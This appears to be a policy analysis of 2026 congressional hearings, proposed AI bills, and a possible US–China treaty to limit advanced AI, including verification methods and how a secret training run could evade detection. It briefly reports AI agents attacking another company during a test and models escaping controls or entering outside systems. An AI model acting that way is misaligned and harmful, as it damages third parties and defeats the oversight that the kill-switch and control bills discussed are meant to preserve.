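The witnesses and panelists disagreed about what the problem was. Kokotajlo thought the dangerous race was between Anthropic and OpenAI. Xue thought talk of a race between the US and China was misleading, while Khanna called the next two years the "defining moment" of that race. Each view leads to a different remedy. If Kokotajlo is right, a US law alone could remove much of the danger, at least while those two companies stay in front. But if Khanna is right, a US law without an agreement might only change who wins the race. The cooperation Xue favours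 could begin with joint research and would not require either country to give up a lead.

Vogel and Kokotajlo also seem to disagree about whether safety slows companies down, though they may have had different safety measures in mind. A company can monitor its AI agents without falling behind, but if it cuts its research computing by four fifths, it will fall behind unless its rivals do the same. Vogel and Kokotajlo appeared a week apart, in different chambers, so neither had to respond to the other. EdexLive's account of the December session quotes Khanna at length but none of the three witnesses, so it shows his position but not whether Bourgon, Chang and Egan agreed with him.

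Attendance is clearest for the Senate hearing, where Kokotajlo opened by addressing both Hawley and Kim. Khanna led both House shadow hearings and is the only member EdexLive names at the December one. Neither shadow hearing has an official attendance record, and no Republican appears in the press accounts of them. The Republican majority's news page for September 23 has an item on Chinese-linked cars but nothing on Khanna's session.

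The leading objections to a pause came from outside these sessions. Johnson made his on television, and Moolenaar issued a written statement. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of House Energy and Commerce, told a technology conference on October 8 that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, agreed that slowing down was not an option, so Khanna can't count on his own party to support the pauses. Guthrie and Lieu both wanted developers to keep a kill switch, the only one of the five principles with clear support from senior members of both parties.

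## Whether an AI treaty could work: the arguments put to Congress

Supporters of a treaty have to answer Guthrie's objections about enforcement and China. They have made their case more fully in interviews, letters and research papers than in public testimony, and it depends on five premises:

1. Both governments fear losing control of AI.
2. Negotiators can define the forbidden activity.
3. Each side can verify that the other complies.
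4. The parties can respond effectively to a violation.
5. Restraint would cost the United States less than racing.

The most detailed proposal comes from Malo Bourgon's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty article by article. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's plan is more drastic than Khanna's, but his would face most of the same problems.

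### Do both governments fear losing control?

Khanna told CBS News on September 20 that "winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war." A week later, according to IANS, he argued that self-improving AI was a bigger risk to China than to the United States because China is a more closed society. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee who lost his seat in November, also thinks China should want to negotiate, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*.

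Xi Jinping has given advocates of a treaty some support. He warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he called on countries to keep it under human control. But his government rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Dario Amodei probably reinforced that view when he urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, so that they would have time to pace development. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "narratives of threat".

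The Trump administration is no keener on a treaty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that the administration was pushing back against "global AI governance" at the UN and the G7, according to Tech Policy Press. Trump claimed on the morning of the September summit that China shared his wish to leave superintelligence alone, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*.

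Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if they held back but each speeds up for fear of the other. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. A government that expected to lose control of its own AI, however, would not want to win the race, and would gladly stop if it could be sure its rival had stopped too. Verification could give it that assurance, but would do little for two governments that both still want to win.

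Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. A disaster might change that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

### Defining the forbidden activity

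Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI, which he describes as AI that trains itself without human beings. He says nobody can build it yet. A company could get around his definition by keeping a few people involved.

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

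- Training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) are banned.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check the code first.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is banned above 10^23.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that many. Either country's inspectors could withhold approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's training run on American soil. Senators would very likely spend most of any hearing on this treaty discussing that clause.

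A limit on training operations also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Like Sam Altman in 2023, Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better algorithms have reduced the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. One invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), accounted for a factor of about seven. The draft therefore also bans research into better methods and restricts monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. That is logical, but it would limit what scientists may study and publish, and in the United States it would very likely face a First Amendment challenge.

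Governments could choose a narrower rule. In one example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test whether advanced models make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and could not widely deploy any model that failed. This would cost much less and is close to the shared testing that Scott Bessent has discussed with China. But existing tests are limited, and a rule on deployment would not cover accidents during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face.

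### How verification would work

On September 20 Khanna said that inspectors could check at data centers whether a model was being used for training or inference. They could do this only after finding the chips.

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. Each country would also give an international technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would need permission to move them. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Few factories make advanced chips, and most are in Taiwan, which makes this more practical. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections through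 an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

The register would depend on honest declarations, so each country would also look for chips that the other had left out. If American officials' suspicions about Megaspeed are right, the US government already has trouble tracking Nvidia's chips after export. Satellites can photograph large buildings and detect their heat, and power consumption can reveal others. Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Nobody has run a realistic test of these estimates. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods because a government could put a data center underground, underwater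 or inside a building that appears to have another purpose.

Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, compare them with the register and look for hidden rooms. They then have to work out what the chips are doing. Training usually keeps thousands of chips working together at a steady load, while inference rises and falls with demand from users, so power readings may distinguish them, which gives Khanna's claim some basis. But Baker and colleagues consider this kind of check "too coarse-grained" to verify rules on specific types of training or deployment, because it can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Modern training also includes long periods in which a model generates answers and learns from the better ones, which can look a lot like inference.

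A more detailed check would compare the chips' activity with what the developer reported. The developer would declare its code, data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors would rerun random segments of the training on computers they trusted. Sensors would also record how heavily the original chips had been used. If the declared training should have taken 60 days but the chips had run at full power for 100, inspectors would ask what the chips had been used for during the other 40 days.

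That is one of six methods, or "layers", that Baker and colleagues identify. In principle, each could verify an entire agreement alone, and using several together would catch more cheating. The working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

| Method | What it could reveal | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Which code and data a chip used | Partly; versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
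| Taps on connections between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | No; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Chip use that the developer did not declare | No; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites and false declarations | Yes, but how well they would work is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a company did | Yes, with the same doubt |
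| National intelligence | Any of these, without the other side's cooperation | Yes, with the same doubt |

The first three methods are more precise, but a determined government could probably get around them today. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant chip security features. Replacing insecure chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features to take two to five years to develop. Very little money has gone into this work. The RAND paper lists $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. Congress could increase that funding without waiting for a treaty.

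The methods that are ready rely on people, and large projects need many of them. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Many of them could expose a violation, but only if they dared to. In the same September 20 interview, Khanna discussed a constituent, the scholar Min Zin, whom China's Ministry of State Security had held for 100 days without access to a lawyer. A Chinese engineer would need considerable courage to report a secret training run to foreign inspectors. Today's methods would therefore probably work better in the United States than in China, and a sceptical senator would want the opposite. Companies may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of their research.

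### A secret training run in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips is:

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{(8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 29{,}000$$

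Assuming each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 30,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence agencies could probably find such a site.

The developer has several ways to make the site less visible. The rows on better algorithms assume that algorithms keep improving threefold each year, as they have in the past, and that the developer wants a model as capable as the original.

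| Change to the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Take a year instead of 100 days | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Wait one year for better algorithms | 9,600 | 13.5 MW |
| Wait three years for better algorithms | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| Wait three years, then take a year | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| Divide the original run among 30 sites | 960 at each | 1.4 MW at each |

One year of progress reduces the run to just under 10,000 chips, and three years reduce it to close to the size at which Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could detect it. Even the chip count in the first row may be too high. Chips work about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, and if they also achieved 50 percent of their peak speed, the original run would need fewer than 12,000.

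Dividing the work among distant sites wastes computing time because the connections are slow, so the developer would need more chips than the table shows. It would also need more people, who might talk. But satellite images would show only 30 fairly ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and checks on who has owned each chip since it left the factory could still expose such a scheme.

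By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^24 operations, where the MIRI ban begins, would need only about 290 chips for 100 days, so violations would be much harder to detect. A limit of 10^26 would be easier to police, at least at first, but would give less protection against dangerous models because it would permit far more capable ones.

Scher and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by banning research that improves algorithms. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and algorithms both keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models while societies prepare defences against them. This aim is more modest and, given these numbers, more realistic. At the start of 2025 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors could at least watch the largest projects.

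### What happens after a violation

In the September 20 interview, Margaret Brennan asked Khanna how the United States could cooperate with companies that copied its AI. She cited warnings from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. Khanna replied that the United States and China could "trust and verify", as Reagan had with the Soviet Union. He added that the copying was a reason to regulate American models, since some of their safeguards would protect the rest of the world.

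The second part of his answer is weak. A developer that trains on another model's answers can leave out the refusals. The copying also doesn't prove that China would break a treaty, because no treaty forbids it. But it suggests that Chinese companies will take valuable technology when the penalties are small, so a treaty would need penalties that mattered to Beijing. Brennan also cited a Bloomberg report that China was preparing to spend about $300 billion over five years on data centers that state-owned firms would run. Sanctions on a single company would do little to deter a project that the state wanted.

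Baker and colleagues suggest that a government with ambiguous evidence of a violation could ask for an explanation, then demand a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the suspected computers. For serious violations, they list responses ranging from sanctions to cyber or military attack. Scher and colleagues also allow for force as a last resort. An attack on a Chinese data center could start a war between nuclear powers, so Beijing might not believe the threat. A threat to resume American AI development would be easier to believe, but it loses its value if China has already gained a decisive advantage by the time anyone detects the violation.

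The MIRI treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a country might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before others could intervene, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, the entire training run lasts 100 days, and a diplomatic dispute over whether inspectors could enter the building might easily take longer. If governments instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

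Other countries matter too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach today's most advanced level within a couple of years. Fitzpatrick wants an international solution for much the same reason and compares AI to climate change, which no single country can solve.

### The cost of restraint

Opponents argue that the United States would give up too much. In January the FDD witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that AI would determine whether America and its allies or a group of totalitarian regimes led in virtually every technology. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Scher and colleagues accept much of this, writing that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo some of AI's benefits, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose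 costs on industry and financial markets.

Supporters of a treaty think having no treaty would be worse, because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't settle whether a treaty is needed. A senator who put the risk at 1 percent might still support a treaty, but only if they believed it would reduce that risk. If China cheated successfully, the United States could lose its lead and still face the danger, which is a good reason to develop ways to verify compliance before agreeing to strict limits.

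Opponents' concern about copying is in tension with their fear of a pause. If Yusuf Mahmood is right that distillation explains why Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, then Chinese developers would also slow down when they had no new American models to copy, though they would probably not stop, because they have talented researchers of their own. Like Mike Johnson, Scher and colleagues think that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with today's leaders in only about six months.

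Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make restraint less useful. Khanna said on December 3 that people were already using Chinese ones to launch automated attacks, according to EdexLive. The MIRI draft accepts that copies already downloaded will stay in use, and is meant only to stop people from improving them substantially. A treaty could still prevent more dangerous successors, but would do little about the cyberattacks Khanna described.

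Baker and colleagues argue that verification could also help American companies earn more, because the United States might be able to lift some broad export bans if it could check how China used exported chips. The FDD witness, who wants to keep advanced chips out of China altogether, would presumably not see this as a benefit.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Khanna told CBS News that the world had verified agreements before and could do it again. Officials carried out hundreds of inspections in the early years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show only that governments can agree to these measures, which may not work for AI.

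The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are difficult to make, and only a few factories can produce the best ones. The comparison is weaker for how chips are used, because a data center training a forbidden model can look exactly like one answering customers' questions, while a missile silo is easy to recognize. Unlike a warhead, a stolen model can also be copied, because it is a file.

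Inspections are another difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union could tell each other where their nuclear bases were without giving away a weapon, but an AI company that showed inspectors its code and model weights could be giving away its most valuable product. Baker and colleagues therefore want tools that run an agreed test on the model and reveal little more than whether it passed.

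Warheads also have no civilian use, while the chips that train AI models also run hospital software and search engines. The NPT is a closer parallel than START because it lets countries keep nuclear power stations if they accept inspections. The MIRI draft would similarly let existing AI services continue under supervision. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT. Scher and colleagues regard the creation of even one superintelligence as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard an AI treaty would need a much better record than the NPT's. A treaty with a smaller aim, such as common safety tests, could survive a few failures.

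The last difference is private ownership, so an AI treaty would need a domestic law to support it. The chemical weapons treaty is a precedent for inspecting private companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could also take over chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation. Beijing, by contrast, can instruct the state-owned firms that run its new data centers to cooperate, or to hide what they are doing.

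## From hearings to legislation

Congress could build on bills already before it to write the domestic law that an AI treaty would need. By mid-September 2026, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). None of the bills that would restrict the most advanced models has become law.

### How testimony reaches a bill

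Committee staff write many first drafts of bills, and they can take ideas, definitions and numbers from testimony. A witness who suggests a threshold or a penalty saves the staff work.

Testimony also adds to the public record that Congress can cite to justify a law, which can matter in court. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, rejecting the companies' argument that it violated their freedom of speech. The majority relied partly on evidence from three years of congressional hearings. Government lawyers would want similar hearings to cite if they had to defend the MIRI treaty's limits on research into AI training methods.

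Members can use a hearing to find allies. After Yusuf Mahmood's testimony in April, Ro Khanna could tell Republicans that a witness from a pro-Trump think tank also wanted more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A bill then needs a markup, a meeting where the committee debates amendments and votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The committee chair decides which bills get a markup, and most never do. Bills that get one must still compete for time on the floor.

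Sponsors often avoid that competition by attaching their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Senators added the GAIN AI Act to the 2025 bill. It would have made chip designers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. The final act did order the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which was much easier to agree on than a restriction on sales.

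### What the rest of the chamber can learn from a hearing

Most members never watch a given hearing. In *Information and Congressional Hearings* (2000), Daniel Diermeier and Timothy Feddersen modelled how it might still influence them. In their model, a committee knows more about a problem than the rest of the chamber and may want a different policy. A hearing takes staff time and attention, so the committee's willingness to hold one can inform other members, even if the testimony reveals little.

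A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 30 of every 100 problems a committee studies are serious enough to need a law, and only the committee can tell which. The chamber will pass a bill only if it thinks the problem is more than 50 percent likely to be serious. Without further information, the chamber puts the chance at 30 percent and passes no bill.

Now suppose the committee holds a hearing on all 30 serious problems, but thinks only 14 of the other 70 worth the cost. The chance that a problem with a hearing is serious is:

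$$\frac{30}{30 + 14} \approx 68\%$$

The chamber passes the bill. But if hearings also bring television coverage, the committee might hold them on 42 of the 70 minor problems as well. The chance that a problem given a hearing is serious then falls to 30 out of 72, or about 42 percent, and the chamber does nothing, even though all 30 serious problems got hearings.

By this reasoning, Republicans should have learned more from Josh Hawley's September 2026 hearing on loss of control than from Khanna's shadow hearing a week earlier, because Hawley's hearing covered dangers that his own party's president and Speaker did not want to regulate. His colleagues may still have discounted it, because he has criticized technology companies for years and doing so hurts him less politically than it would hurt most Republicans.

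Television coverage is a complication. Ju Yeon Park, in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), measured how often members use hearings to send political messages. She had people compare statements from hearings, then trained a program on their judgments and applied it to 12,820 House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Minority members grandstanded more when the president's party controlled Congress. Grandstanding was also more common on committees covering subjects the president dominates, such as foreign affairs. Khanna was in both situations in 2026. This gives other members a reason to treat his sessions as weak evidence about the risk, even if he is sincere.

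Hearings can also put pressure on other committees. Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995) that ambitious chairs hold hearings that are not tied to a bill to claim new subjects for their committees. A rival committee that has ignored a subject may then act to avoid losing it. Their study is better evidence of why chairs hold these hearings than of how often the hearings lead to laws.

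The best-measured effect of hearings is on public opinion. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared monthly presidential approval from 1953 to 2006 with the number of days committees spent investigating the executive branch each month. Twenty more days of investigative hearings in a month was associated with a drop of roughly 2.5 percentage points in approval. Congress might have investigated more when a president was already in trouble, so they also ran a survey experiment. Respondents gave more weight to an accusation when it came from a congressional investigation. In *Investigating the President* (2016), they argue that this political damage gives presidents a reason to change course or accept new laws.

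Twenty days of hearings is a lot, and 2.5 points would rarely be enough to make a president sign a bill he disliked. No comparable experiment measures the effect of hearings on statutes. Committees tend to hold hearings on subjects they already want to legislate on, and an alarming event can produce a hearing and a bill at the same time. With only a few AI bills to examine, the order of events and the sponsors' explanations are the best evidence available.

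### Where the AI bills came from

The table's third column is a judgment based on that evidence. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress convenes, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Related hearing or event in Congress | What else explains it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Senate Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023 | ChatGPT; companies' own calls for licences | An outline that never became law |
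| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | The same hearings, two years earlier | More capable models | Pending |
| Three chip export bills | House and Senate hearings of January and June 2026 | Trump's approval of chip sales; smuggling | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Stuart Russell's testimony of July 2023 | The Hugging Face attack | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, summer 2026 | House science subcommittee hearing of January 2026 | A 2024 task force; new state laws | Pending, with its sponsors revising it |
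| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders's panel of April 2026 | AI incidents over the summer | Pending |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna's shadow hearing of September 2026 | Advice from safety nonprofits | Announced in September |

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is the proposal that hearings most plausibly shaped. Sam Altman and Gary Marcus both asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, and other witnesses called for independent testing in July. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published their outline on September 8. It proposed an independent body to license advanced models, legal liability for AI companies, and export controls to keep the technology from China and Russia. Four days later they held another hearing, partly to discuss it. The senators could also have drawn on Microsoft's licensing proposal, published that May.

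The two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act two years later. The bill would create a testing program at the Energy Department and require developers of advanced models to take part before releasing a model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also propose permanent rules for Congress to consider. The focus on testing before release recalls the 2023 hearings, but the long delay suggests that good testimony and two committed sponsors were not enough to advance a bill.

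### Chips, incidents and employees

The chip bills have a broader coalition. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The bill would let Congress review and block such sales, much as it can with arms exports. Mast's committee held its hearing on winning the "AI arms race" on January 14 and approved the bill a week later. Because he had already written the bill, the hearing probably did more to justify it and gather support than to shape its text.

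The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. In June, David Feith urged senators to pass three bills, which appear to be these two and Mast's. Reports of smuggling explain the demand for location checks better than any single hearing does. The Chip Security Act's sponsors want to keep chips away from China, but the bill might do more than any other pending bill to help verify an agreement with China, because inspectors would need to know where chips are.

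The questioning of Jensen Huang in December may further help the chip bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a greater sense of urgency in Congress after Huang did little to calm members' concerns. Not all of that urgency can be credited to the hearings, since the investigation began with press reports and officials' suspicions.

An incident clearly determined the timing of the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the details. A system would have to meet two conditions:

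- training it must have cost more than $100 million in computing, at US cloud prices;
- a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Russell had asked for a mandatory kill switch at the July 2023 hearing, but Congress took no such step until OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

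The bill would probably not have covered that attack. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents began the attack during a test, using an unreleased model. A hearing would be a good place to find and fix this kind of gap. Four months after its introduction, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

At a hearing in January 2026, Jay Obernolte, chairman of a House science subcommittee, said that his forthcoming Great American AI Act would give CAISI a basis in law, according to his *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*. The draft that he and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June authorized $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That matches the top of the range Mahmood had recommended to Khanna in April. Mahmood may have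 influenced the amount, but Obernolte had decided to write the center into law three months before Mahmood testified. Obernolte traced the idea to the House AI task force, which he led with Lieu and which made 89 recommendations in December 2024.

Part of that draft would make an agreement with China slightly harder, because it would have American agencies build coalitions on AI standards with like-minded governments and expressly excludes China. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, has a different problem because, as introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stronger rules, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped them from doing so.

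Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, the day of Khanna's session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve their companies.

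Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is so broad that a prosecutor could argue it already covers some models on sale, though their developers would dispute that. The act would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. That clause would express Congress's wishes but could not force a president to negotiate.

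Sanders had heard American and Chinese scientists warn about superintelligence at his April panel. But his office justified the bill by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or got into outside systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors also released statements of support from current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Members often get such endorsements from hearing witnesses, but the sponsors got these without holding a hearing.

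Khanna supports the Sanders–Casar bill and has announced his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban AI that improves itself or changes its own goals or shutdown controls until an agency has approved the activity. The agency would license both training and release, and independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties, and that the bill calls for the administration to pursue enforceable agreements.

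News of the bill came five days after the September shadow hearing, too soon for the hearing to have been the bill's main source. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI. MIRI's Malo Bourgon then testified at Khanna's December shadow hearing. The private advice apparently came before the public testimony, which gave the advisers a platform.

### The president and the voluntary accord

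Trump is the most obvious obstacle to any bill that would bind AI companies. In September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord that followed this approach. The leaders were Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. They agreed to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of regulation later. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other".

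Members who oppose new laws can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits. Supporters can fairly reply that a company willing to accept an auditor should not mind a law requiring one. But a law would have to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad result, and a company that welcomes a voluntary audit might oppose it on all three points. Huang's signature also does little for the safety of advanced models, since Nvidia mainly sells chips.

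The November elections improved the bills' chances without removing the president's veto. Democrats won both chambers. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, according to Vanguard's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026), and at least 250 in the House, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. If every member votes and Democrats stay united, they would still need:

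- 4 Republican senators to end debate on most bills, which takes 60 votes;
- 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto;
- 11 Republican senators to approve a treaty.

Democrats are unlikely to unite on every question, because they disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* points out. It predicts that bipartisan measures such as chip controls will have the best chance of passing, and says stronger AI rules may have to go into the defense act or a spending bill. Trump could veto those bills too, but he would then be blocking money or policies that he wants.

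Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the framework the White House sent Congress in March. That framework covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, so a bill that stayed within it would do little about loss of control over AI. Public opinion may be a better source of pressure. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But it is easier to say this in a poll than to vote on it, and the poll did not show which restrictions people would accept.

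### A committee for AI

Divided committee jurisdiction slows these bills further. In the House, a kill switch bill goes to one committee and a chip export bill to another. A bill that also creates an agency, imposes criminal penalties and regulates companies may have to go through several committees, and any chair who dislikes it or wants a competing bill to pass first can delay it.

Several Democrats therefore want a special committee. Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for one on September 9, and Ben Ray Luján followed on September 24. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wanted it to hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate the existing committees. He said informal working groups could teach senators about AI but could not provide sustained oversight. In November, John Hickenlooper (2026) made a similar proposal in a letter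 to the two candidates for Democratic leader. He also asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. His committee would leave the power to write laws with existing committees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has also proposed a joint committee, arguing in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that automated AI research is urgent enough to justify it.

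That limit would make the committee easier to create, because current chairs would lose less. But the committee could only recommend bills, not mark them up or send them to the floor. By contrast, Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, the power to report bills to both chambers, and that committee controlled nuclear legislation for three decades. Giving an AI committee the same power would require the chairs of Commerce, Judiciary, Banking and other committees to give up a subject that is becoming more important.

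Current and prospective committee chairs have shown little interest in a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the current Commerce chairman, said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Ron Wyden and Sanders, who both expect to chair committees, did not endorse the idea. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on December 1. By December 4, senators had not decided whether to create a new committee.

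A joint committee could help with an international agreement even without the power to write laws. Members of both chambers, who would have to pass the laws needed to carry out a treaty, could use it to question the same inspectors, intelligence officials and engineers. If Talbert and his coauthors are right, its hearings might also push other committees to act. The House Select Committee on the CCP has kept attention on chips and China despite similar limits.

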